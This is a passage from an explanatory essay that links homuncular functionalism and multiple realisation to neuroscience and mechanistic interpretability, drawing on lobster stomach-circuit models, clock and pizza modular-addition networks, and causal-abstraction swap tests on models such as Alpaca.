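| Queen takes a pawn | −8 (the opponent takes the queen) | +1 |
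| Knight takes a bishop | 0 (the opponent takes the knight) | +3 |
| Rook leaves a pawn undefended | −1 (the opponent takes the pawn) | 0 |

The office takes the bishop because that move's score, 0, is the highest number in the middle column. An opponent might say that the office saw through the trap involving the pawn, though no clerk knows what a trap is.

A machine can do the third clerk's job. Computers store numbers as strings of 1s and 0s, and one way to avoid minus signs is to add 10 to every score. The knight's 0 then becomes 10, or 1010 in binary, and the rook's −1 becomes 9, or 1001. The machine can find the larger number by checking, from left to right, whether the two digits in each place are the same. They first differ in the third place, where the knight's number has a 1, so the knight's number is larger. Each check has a yes-or-no answer, which a few transistors can compute.

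We can divide the other jobs in the same way. A knight has at most eight moves, so the program lists the legal ones by checking whether each move stays on the board, whether a piece of the same colour is already on the target square, and whether the move would expose the king to capture. To score a position, the program goes through the 64 squares, looks up a number for each piece and adds the numbers.

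### Why the division ends

Explaining a player by a little man inside him, and that man by another, never ends if each is as able as the last. In the office, each step down takes less ability, from playing chess, to knowing the rules, to comparing numbers, to answering a question about two digits. Dennett's requirement rules out a clerk whose job is to pick the best move, because that clerk would need all the skill we wanted to explain.

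The requirement doesn't quite prove that the division must end, because a quantity can keep shrinking without reaching zero. We know the division ends for chess because the finished program runs on a machine. Nobody has completed the division for the brain, so it is a hypothesis that a complete one exists.

The skill that no single clerk has comes from the clerks' number and organisation. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring about 1.5 million positions. In his 1975 paper *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins defined analysing an ability as showing that it consists of simpler abilities, organised so that they are exercised in a particular order. Workers on an assembly line, for example, build a car though none of them could build one alone. The analysis explains more if the simpler abilities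 are much less sophisticated than the original, if they differ from it in kind, and if the organisation is more complex. Dividing chess skill into skill at openings, middle games and endings would therefore explain little.

Cummins's version does not need homunculi, or even separate parts. When a child does long multiplication on paper, the same child multiplies single digits, carries and adds. So psychologists can correctly analyse an ability into steps without finding a different place in the brain for each one.

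Cummins later concluded that most laws of psychology describe effects that still need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who are played the syllable "ba" while watching someone's lips form "ga" often report hearing "da". This is a fairly stable generalisation about whole people, but it does not explain why anyone hears "da". To explain that, psychologists have to analyse how people combine sight and sound. On Cummins's view, higher-level generalisations are still true, but they explain less than Fodor thought.

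William Lycan kept the homunculi and added more levels. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, credit him with the name "homuncular functionalism". Functionalists, who define mental states by their roles, had often worked with two levels, a role and the material that fills it. Lycan argued that the same item can be both a role and something that fills one. Comparing scores helps fill the larger role of choosing a move, but it is also a role that different circuits could fill. An engineer can in turn treat each circuit as a role that different arrangements of transistors could fill. So there is no single point at which psychology stops and machinery begins.

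Lycan also held that having a belief is having a certain kind of state in one or more of a person's "departments". If so, when someone has a belief, we should be able to find the particular parts of them that are in that state, at least in the upper layers. Dennett had already described a chess program that seems to be a counterexample.

### The queen that comes out early

The designer of one chess program complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent who expects the queen to come out can attack it with weaker pieces and gain time while it retreats. But Dennett pointed out in *Brainstorms* that nothing in the rival program stated that the queen should come out early.

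Chandler (2000) reports in *On Being Inexplicit* how Cummins thought this could happen. Suppose a program prefers to bring out its less valuable pieces first, but also prefers aggressive moves. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces can make few aggressive moves, so the more valuable ones tend to come out sooner than they would under the first preference alone.

An even simpler program, which adds a small bonus for every square one of its pieces could move to, would have the same habit. After both sides have opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares from its starting square, but could reach 13 if it moved to the right-hand edge of the board. Moving the king's knight to its usual square only increases the number it can reach from three to five. The program will therefore tend to bring out its queen early, although its scoring rule contains nothing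 specific to queens or the opening.

Breaking either program into its parts explains the habit completely, but no single part contains the habit. Someone who searched the code for an instruction about early queen moves would find none and might wrongly conclude that the designer's remark was false. Researchers who look for character traits inside language models have to allow for the same possibility. The two programs produce the same habit through different mechanisms, so we can't infer the mechanism from the habit alone.

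The generalisation is partly autonomous. An opponent can use it in game after game without seeing the code, but someone who knew the scoring rule would predict some of its exceptions, such as positions in which the queen has more freedom at home. It is also much less stable across changes to the program than across opponents, because a programmer could end the habit by removing the bonus.

Fodor denied that such cases count against his view. He held that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only when the agent has an internal state with the right content, a position he summed up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Chandler explains that, for Fodor, everyday talk about beliefs resembles everyday talk about water. People call many impure liquids water, but chemists found that H₂O is what quenches thirst, and the impure liquids count as water only in a derivative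 sense. Fodor and Cummins both class bringing the queen out early as procedural knowledge, meaning that the program has a way of doing it but no stored statement that it should.

Chandler prefers to call it a tacit desire. On this proposal, something tacitly desires a result if it has a trait whose function is to bring that result about and no internal state that represents the goal. The proposal suits a fungus that strangles roundworms, since it strangles them to feed. It suits Dennett's program less well, because the designer was criticising the early queen moves, so they were probably an unintended side effect rather than a function.

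Fodor's distinction is sound, but it concerns what should count as a "belief", and the prediction works whatever we call it. In *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett (2001) retells an example from Douglas Hofstadter that avoids the question of belief. A computer keeps running because it is printing the digits of pi, and pi is irrational, so the digits never end. This explanation can be correct even if no part of the program states that pi is irrational.

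The chess case does not support Dennett's conclusion that patterns found by treating things as agents are "not reducible in any meaningful sense" to physical patterns. We have just derived the queen's habit from a scoring rule, which is a reduction by Nagel's standard or something very close to it. The case shows only the weaker point that some terms in the higher-level description do not match a part of the program.

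### Whether a part can know or decide anything

The clerks in the office are people, so it makes sense to say that one of them knows the rules. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny that we can say this about parts of a brain. Their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) revived a charge that psychologists had faced in the 1960s, that thoughts belong to people and not to their parts. They hold that "her brain decided" is senseless rather than false, because we judge what people believe and decide by what they say and do, and a brain does not say or do anything of that kind. They took this from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that we can say something sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one.

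Dennett replied that the remark about what behaves like a human being supports his view. He argued, as he had to the earlier critics, that some parts are enough like people for words such as "guess" and "decide" to apply to them. He considered this an empirical discovery. Bennett and Hacker had anticipated the reply that neuroscientists use these words in a special, weaker sense. They objected that neuroscientists then draw conclusions that follow only from the ordinary sense.

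In the chess program, we can say exactly what the thinner sense is. The move lister "knows" how a knight moves only in the sense that, given a board, it produces the right squares, and we could drop the word "knows" without losing anything. Bennett and Hacker's warning matters more for the brain, where often nobody can yet supply the plainer description. If a theorist says only that one brain area "decides", they have brought back the little man. The designer's remark about the queen ascribes a thought to the whole player, so it does not confuse the player with a part, but Bennett and Hacker would still reject it unless the program behaved enough like a human being.

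### Who reads the ones and zeros

Dennett's division ends with simple operations on 1s and 0s. John Searle objected in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a machine contains voltages but no 1s or 0s until someone interprets the voltages that way. If so, the division has not got rid of the homunculus, because it needs an interpreter outside the machine.

For example, suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is OR. The wiring alone doesn't determine which operation the circuit performs.

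But the machine works whether or not anyone settles this. If the office's third clerk were a circuit, the same voltages would lead to the same chess move whatever we called them. Haugeland's motto for the general idea was that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that a machine can preserve the meaning of symbols while responding only to their physical form, provided that its rules match the relations between the things the symbols stand for.

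This reply explains how a machine can go from true statements to true conclusions without understanding either, but not why the symbols mean anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the theory officially assume that the simplest symbols have meanings and leave it to others to explain how. The programmers and players of a chess program supply the meaning by treating certain voltages as a queen, but a brain has no programmer. So Searle's objection does not undermine the account of how the program selects its moves, but it shows that breaking a system into simpler parts cannot by itself explain why a brain state is about a queen.

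### Neurons with interests of their own

In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, Dennett (2013) describes "trying to undo a mistake" of his own about where the division into simpler parts ends. He had been thinking of the neuron as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled it in 1943, as a switch that fires when its inputs reach a threshold. They had proved that networks of such switches could in principle carry out any computation, so the neuron seemed an ideal place for the division to end. Dennett now thought each neuron was "a little agent with an agenda".

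One reason was that neurons descend from single cells that lived independently for about a billion years. Another was the way the brain distributes resources. A computer powers every circuit regardless of how much work it does, but Dennett suggested that a neuron without work stops receiving the chemical signals it needs and eventually dies. He thought this might explain why brain tissue takes on new jobs so readily. When Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together, the brain area devoted to them shrank, freeing tissue for other uses, and returned to nearly its old size after he removed the stitches. In people who wear a blindfold for long enough, the visual cortex begins to respond to touch.

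These experiments show that parts of the brain can change jobs, unlike the clerks in the office. They do not show that neurons compete for work, because a simple rule that strengthens active connections and weakens idle ones might have similar results. Dennett called his proposal "very speculative" and said he would be thrilled if 20 per cent of it was right. He had already dismissed the idea that neurons are conscious in 2008.

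The regress still ends on the revised view, but at a lower point. In a 2017 book that Gessell and De Brigard quote, Dennett placed the machine-like parts inside the neuron, among the proteins that move materials around the cell. The larger change is that no manager assigns the work, as one would in an office. Dennett's neurons form alliances and compete for influence, more like traders in a market. He pointed out that people in New York can buy almost any kind of food although no official plans the supply. Economists can generalise about such a market, so a whole can have stable generalisations even when its parts compete, but the stability then needs explaining. Dennett described a well-ordered mind as an achievement, and suggested that obsessions and delusions occur when one alliance gains control. Generalisations about what people sensibly do would then hold only while the alliances stay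 in balance.

Dennett had long doubted that anything in the brain is in charge, and the point appears again in an interview published by Tufts Now (2020): "there is no traffic cop in your head". Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, accepts that no inner person runs the brain but denies that control must therefore be scattered. Her example is a ship whose crew's instrument readings go onto a single map. A computer uses the map to choose a course, and the crew carry out the resulting orders without understanding them. No crew member knows where the ship is, but because the map guides it, the ship can adjust to a new situation in a way that a termite colony, where each insect just follows its own routine, cannot. A chess program is like the ship, because every part works from one stored record of the board. Treating neurons as agents does not show whether a brain is more like the ship or the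 colony, which is a question for neuroscience.

Gessell and De Brigard see a more serious problem for decomposition. Psychologists who start from the top divide memory into jobs such as storing and retrieving, and neuroscientists then look for the tissue that does each job. Suppose others start from the bottom and find a network whose activity is best described as predicting whether some property P is present. If neurons have interests of their own, P may not appear anywhere in the analysis of memory, and the two hierarchies might never connect. This is the reverse of the early queen, because here a truth about a part matches nothing in the account of the whole.

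Dennett could answer that the two descriptions can be compatible. Even if a clerk in the office works only for the pay, an account of how the office plays chess can leave out the pay and still be correct. That holds as long as the clerks keep to their jobs. If they moved to whichever desk paid best, the account would soon be out of date, and predicting how the office would play next month would require knowing about the pay.

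## Stomach rhythms and modular addition: networks alike in behaviour and different inside

Two chess programs that score positions differently can both bring the queen out early. Fodor relied on cases like this, in which different realisers follow one law, but he and Kim often had to argue from examples that nobody could examine, such as Martians in pain. Researchers can now examine some real cases. They have simulated millions of versions of the nerve circuit that drives a lobster's stomach, and analysed small neural networks that learned modular addition, apparently by different methods.

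### Twenty million stomach circuits

The muscles around the rear part of a lobster's stomach contract in a fixed order, about once every second and a half. A small group of nerve cells produces this pattern, which physiologists call the pyloric rhythm:

1. The pacemaker cells fire a burst of impulses, which silences two kinds of follower cell, LP and PY.
2. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast-acting connection.
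3. PY fires next, because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a slower connection.
4. The pacemaker fires again and the cycle repeats.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the cells and connections have to be set to produce the stomach rhythm. Their computer model had three cells (one for the whole pacemaker group, one LP and one PY) and seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of each ion channel. Each connection could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage almost completely. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ combinations.

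| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| The timing also matches real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

For the last row, they used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and the gap between one cell's burst and the next. A model counted as normal if every feature was within two standard deviations of its average across the lobsters.

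The normal circuits had very different settings. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues then picked three normal circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and most connections in these circuits still varied over the whole range.

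The settings still matter. Four in five circuits failed to produce the right firing order, and circuits with identical connections produced quite different rhythms when their cells differed. A connection strength that ruins the rhythm in one circuit can be harmless in another, because the other settings compensate for it. The speed of the rhythm also depended heavily on which pacemaker the circuit had. So we can infer little about the settings from the order of firing, but we still need to know something about the cells to predict the speed.

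A simulation can show which circuits would work, but it can't establish which ones lobsters have. *Models Wagging the Dog* uses experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary so widely, and whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* supports the original result, but its evidence also comes from models. In these, seven of 15 settings ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values, although the circuits all had similar timing.

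Living cells provide a better test. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements showing that the same identified neuron can have several times more of a given ion channel in one animal than in another. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected living neurons to a simulated one and found that changing the artificial connections could compensate for differences between the living cells. This shows that real neurons can compensate in the way the models do, but not how much of the possible variety occurs in nature.

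### When the water warms up

Prinz and colleagues suspected that fewer circuits would qualify if they also had to keep working when the animal's own signalling chemicals altered the cells. Changes in temperature pose a similar challenge, because a crab is about as warm as the sea around it and warming speeds up some ion channels more than others. Settings that balance at 11°C might therefore not balance at 20°C.

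Marder's laboratory tested this on the pyloric circuit of crabs. In 2010 it reported that the rhythm became roughly four times faster between 7°C and 23°C, but each cell kept its place in the cycle. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues heated circuits above 23°C. The rhythms became less regular and eventually broke down, but recovered when the circuits were cooled. At these temperatures, circuits varied more between crabs than at moderate ones, and rhythms were less regular in crabs that had been kept in cold water than in those kept in warm water.

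Chemical changes had similar results. Haley, Hampton and Marder reported in 2018 that the rhythm generally survived between about pH 6.1 and pH 8.8 but not at greater extremes. In a 2009 experiment, the same laboratory linked pairs of crab neurons through artificial connections and added serotonin. The pairs responded consistently on average, but some behaved abnormally.

Models help explain why circuits that look alike can fail differently. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* disturbed 100 model circuits that had similar rhythms but different settings. The rhythms survived changes to the connections between cells better than changes to the cells' own channels. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* used a model with 31 settings to study how a change in one can make up for a change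 in another. A circuit of this kind can tolerate large changes in some settings and be highly sensitive to changes in others, and warming changes many settings at once.

The generalisation that the cells fire in a certain order, each at its own point in the cycle, therefore holds for crabs from about 7°C to 23°C. Within that range, a physiologist can predict the order without knowing which of the many workable settings a particular crab has. The physiologist would need to know those settings to predict how that crab's rhythm will fail at 30°C. Conditional irrelevance holds for this circuit over a range of conditions, and recordings made only in normal conditions would not show where that range ends.

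### Adding on a clock face

Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12, and call the rule modular addition. We can do the sum with angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

A neural network can do the same sum if it stores each number as a point on a circle. Let the first coordinate be how far the point is above the centre, which is the cosine of its angle, and the second how far it is to the right, which is the sine. Then 7 is at (−0.87, −0.50) and 8 is at (−0.50, −0.87). Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

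cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. This puts the point level with the centre and one unit to the right, at 3 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its direction matches the point's. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

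This is the clock method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found it in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They examined the weights and activations, then checked their account by removing parts of the calculation. They were studying grokking, where a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the circular mechanism grew gradually during training. The network later lost the parts that had memorised answers.

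### The pizza method

To use the clock method, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that average the two points instead. The average of 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), which points to half past seven, or 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is 3 o'clock again.

All the pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, from half past one to half past seven. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area nearest to a line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, which is how the method got its name. The midpoints are not all equally useful, however:

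| Pair that adds up to 3 | Angle between the numbers | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 30° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 90° | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 150° | 0.26 |

The pizza method multiplies all its scores by the distance in the last column, which is the cosine of half the angle between the numbers. For 7 and 8, the right answer scores 0.13 higher than the next-best answers, but for 5 and 10 it scores only 0.03 higher. The method fails when the numbers are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is always the centre of the dial. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10.

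Networks compensate for this weakness by using several dials. Zhong and colleagues trained theirs to add modulo 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but some came close. In one pizza network, each number was 17/59 of a turn past the previous one on the first dial, 3/59 on the second and 44/59 on the third. Two numbers that differ by 26 are therefore 177° apart on the first dial, where the method barely separates the possible answers. But they are 116° apart on the second and 140° apart on the third, and the network adds the scores from all three.

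The method a network used depended largely on attention, the part of a transformer that adjusts how much weight each input gets. Normal attention depends on the inputs, so a network can use it to multiply. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with normal attention to one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. They used a measure from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the correct answer's score depends less on the distance between the two numbers. The measure was 0.85 for the network with normal attention, as expected for the clock method, and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. When they isolated a single dial in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

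When the networks were disturbed by keeping only their three main dials, the clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one dial, the pizza network got 32.8% right, and it failed completely when the two numbers being added were certain distances apart. Like the stomach circuits, the two networks behave alike in normal conditions and fail differently when disturbed.

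Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the attention and the width of the network, and found sharp switches between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in a circle. They concluded that networks can learn surprisingly different algorithms even on a simple task with a fixed set of examples.

### One algorithm or two

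McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare the two versions to programs that search a road network in the same order but store their lists of places differently.

The shared algorithm is a loose form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a sum into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can add 7 and 8 modulo 12 by adding them modulo 3, which gives 0, and modulo 4, which gives 3. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 3, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12.

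The exact theorem can't split a sum modulo 59, because 59 is prime. But a network arranges the 59 numbers in a different order on each of its dials, so neighbours on one dial are usually far apart on another. On each dial, some neurons respond to a band of numbers around the right answer. Only the right answer is at the centre of the band on every dial, so it gets the highest total.

This description is coarser than "clock" or "pizza", but it still yields predictions. McCracken and colleagues derived that the number of dials a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so each doubling of the modulus adds roughly the same number of dials. They found this pattern in networks of several designs. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use dials that divided the numbers into exact groups. They could also replace the neurons' activity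 with fitted sine waves in networks with one to four layers, usually without making the answers worse.

One exception to the logarithmic rule is a simple network with one hidden layer that takes plain labels as inputs instead of points it learns to arrange. It uses nearly every possible dial, which means about half as many dials as there are numbers. Adding a layer or letting the network arrange the points reduces the number of dials, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They conjecture that related algorithms will appear in networks trained on other ways of combining mathematical objects, but the evidence so far comes mainly from modular addition and reordering lists.

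Much the same team later went further, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the supposed clock and pizza networks are nearly the same even in detail. They plotted the inputs to the first layer of neurons after the attention step in two networks that Zhong's team had published, one of each type. The clock method should have produced a circle, since it keeps every point on the rim of the dial, but both networks produced the filled disc that averaging gives. The results were similar across 703 trained networks, and the team concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

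They did find one design that looked different. When a network receives the two numbers side by side instead of mixed together, its first layer forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate. A torus can be flattened into the disc, so they count the two shapes as one family.

This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but it does not settle whether the whole networks are, because networks with similar first layers could still differ in their final scores, which are what Zhong's team measured. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the distance measure to networks trained to add modulo 31 with several learning rules. They all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the pizza network's 0.17. The paper also argues against relying on how well a formula fits, because clock-type formulas explained 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza.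 There therefore seems to be a real difference between final scores that depend on distance and those that don't, whether or not "clock" is the right name for the mechanism.

The circle is more widely accepted than either method. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and calls the pattern a robust regularity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how neurons that each follow one dial combine to give a single answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a different kind of network, which receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. This network contains products of sines and cosines like those in the clock identities.

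*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) covers all these cases with one formula: turn each number into a point on a circle, combine the points by adding their angles, and turn the result back into a number. This formula fits more networks than the clock description does, partly because it is less specific. For example, it leaves open whether a network will fail on opposite numbers and how many dials it needs.

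Some evidence also comes from a language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses one compact circuit both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month is six months after August. As long as that circuit still controls the answers, we can expect the model to get new questions of this kind right, so checking whether the generalisation still holds may involve looking inside the model. The small networks trained only to add have a simpler limit, since one that learned to add the numbers from 0 to 58 cannot take 60 as an input.

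### Coarse wholes and fine parts

Whether clocks and pizzas count as one algorithm depends on how finely we describe them, and the same problem affects multiple realisation in general. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had made multiple realisation look common by describing minds coarsely, so that a human and an octopus could both be hungry, while describing brains so finely that hardly any two would match.

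Bechtel and Mundale expected mental states and brain states to match much better if both were described in the same amount of detail, whether fine or coarse. If psychologists described hunger in as much detail as philosophers described brains, human hunger and octopus hunger would look different, since the two animals search for food in quite different ways. Neuroscientists usually describe brains in less detail than that. They identify corresponding areas in monkey and human brains, and use discoveries about one to study the other.

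Modular addition fits this criticism well. At a coarse grain, the clock and pizza networks both give correct sums by combining several dials. At a finer grain, the final scores depend on distance in one network and hardly at all in the other, and something in their mechanisms must account for this difference. We get one behaviour with two realisers only when we combine the coarse description of what the networks do with the fine description of how they do it.

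The stomach circuits fit it less well. Prinz's team described the behaviour finely, requiring 15 features to match within 10%, and the settings still varied enormously. Saying that the circuits all have the same wiring and work by rebound from inhibition is too coarse to explain the rhythm, because that description also covers most of the 16 million circuits that did not produce the right order of firing. An intermediate description, based on how the settings balance, might match the rhythm better, but it would have to group circuits with very different cells and connections.

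Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). On their account, two things multiply realise a kind only if they meet four conditions:

- One science or way of classifying puts them in the same kind.
- Another puts them in different kinds.
- The differences between them affect how they do what makes them members of the shared kind.
- These differences are not just the ordinary variation that occurs among members of that kind.

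A red corkscrew and a blue one fail the test, because colour doesn't help remove a cork. A corkscrew that pulls with a single lever and one that uses toothed wheels do better, because they remove corks in different ways. Polger and Shapiro think that few of the standard examples from psychology pass, and that differences between brains are often more like differences in colour, or small differences between corkscrews of one design.

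The two adding networks plausibly pass the test if Zhong's team is right, because multiplying coordinates and averaging them are different ways to find a sum, but they probably fail if Moisescu-Pareja's team is right. We therefore can't use the test to decide this case until the researchers agree about the mechanisms. The stomach circuits easily meet the third condition, since the strength of a connection affects the rhythm. They less clearly meet the requirement that the circuits be of different kinds, because physiologists would not usually classify two circuits with the same cells and wiring as different kinds just because one has stronger connections.

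Kenneth Aizawa's *Multiple realization by compensatory differences* (2013) defends a looser standard. A wire's electrical resistance depends on its material, length and thickness. If one wire is twice as long as another of the same material but has twice the cross-section, the two have the same resistance. For Aizawa, such compensating differences are enough for multiple realisation, and the stomach circuits are a much more complicated example. Carrie Figdor's *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (2010) gives a different reply to Bechtel and Mundale. Neuroscientists have their own word, degeneracy, for cases in which different structures have the same function, so they do not always assume that a shared function means a shared mechanism.

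This dispute is partly about how to use the phrase "multiple realisation". Aizawa would count the stomach circuits as a case of it and a strict reader of Polger and Shapiro might not, but both could accept all the measurements. Whether the circuits count matters to Fodor's argument, which requires realisers of different physical kinds. It matters much less to autonomy in the sense of conditional irrelevance, because a physiologist can predict the order of firing at 15°C without knowing the settings, whether we say those settings differ in kind or in amount.

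Another reply to Bechtel and Mundale is that mixing grains need not be a mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a network has one correct decomposition into parts. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, so the right grain can depend on the task. Someone who only wants correct sums from an intact network can ignore the difference between a clock and a pizza. But an engineer who wants to save memory by keeping only three dials needs to know about it, because one network would still get every sum right while the other would get about one in twelve wrong.

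## A language model comparing prices: testing whether an algorithm describes a network

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly every time. It may add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. We can't tell which from its answers, because both algorithms give the same total. But researchers can change the activations halfway through the calculation and check whether the answer changes as it would if the network used one of them.

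### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test whether an algorithm describes a network. The researcher writes down an algorithm and guesses which activations in the network match each variable. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the results. If the results always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

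The algorithm (a + b) + c adds a and b, then adds c to that partial sum. For 1, 2, 3, the partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5, 6, the partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15. If we run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but replace the partial sum with 9, the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, we run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations that we think hold the partial sum. We then run it on 1, 2, 3, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish the calculation. If our guess is right, the network will output 12 instead of 6.

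A single swap can mislead us, however. The network would also answer 12 if the activations held b + c, because 1 + (5 + 6) is 12 too. Taking the activations from a run on 4, 5, 9 instead separates the two possibilities:

| What the swapped activations hold | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 18 |
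| Only a | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ways to pair one run with another. A perfect result requires the swap to work for every pair.

Some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. For example, 4 and 5 give a partial sum of 9, and so do 3 and 6, but the activations probably differ between the two runs. If we can swap these activations without changing the answer, their differences are irrelevant once we know that the sum is 9. The swap test therefore directly tests conditional irrelevance.

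The swap test also differs from the test of closure in the Game of Life, which compares predictions. A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, finds information that has no effect on the answer. A swap would show this because the answer wouldn't change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that the theory also covers mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part of the network.

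*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Each layer has five candidate algorithms: the layer has added nothing yet, it has added one of the three possible pairs, or it has added all three numbers. The paper also covers algorithms that are only partly faithful to the network, passing some swaps and failing others.

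### Finding the matching activations

A variable in the algorithm can match a group of units rather than a single one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a network that compares two numbers. One unit's activation is the first number minus the second, or zero if that would be negative. Another unit does the same with the numbers swapped. The two activations are equal only when the numbers are, so the variable "are they equal?" matches the pair of units, not either one alone.

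Sometimes a variable matches a mixture of units. Suppose that two units have activations 5 and 1 in one run and 6 and 4 in another, and that the network uses only their total. To give the first run the second run's total of 10 while keeping the difference of 4 between its units, we set the activations to 7 and 3. This is equivalent to rotating the axes so that one measures the total and the other the difference, changing the total, and rotating back.

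A real network has thousands of units per layer, and nobody knows in advance which rotation to use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation by adjusting it little by little until swaps in the network give the answers that the algorithm predicts. This makes the search practical, but a success may come from the search and not from the network, so researchers have to check the result on swaps they did not use in the search.

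### Alpaca and the price tag

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave an early demonstration on a language model not trained specifically for the task. The model, Alpaca, has about seven billion weights and had learned to follow instructions in general. They gave it two bounds and a price, and told it to answer yes only if the price was between the bounds. The amounts were random, in dollars and cents below $10. The bounds were $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. It answered 85% of the questions correctly.

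They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- Lower bound: work out whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave the upper bound to the final step.
- Both bounds: check the price against each bound separately, and answer yes if it passes both checks.
- Midpoint: find the point halfway between the bounds, and answer yes if the price is no further from it than half the gap.
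- Interval: store the two bounds together as one interval, and then compare the price with it.

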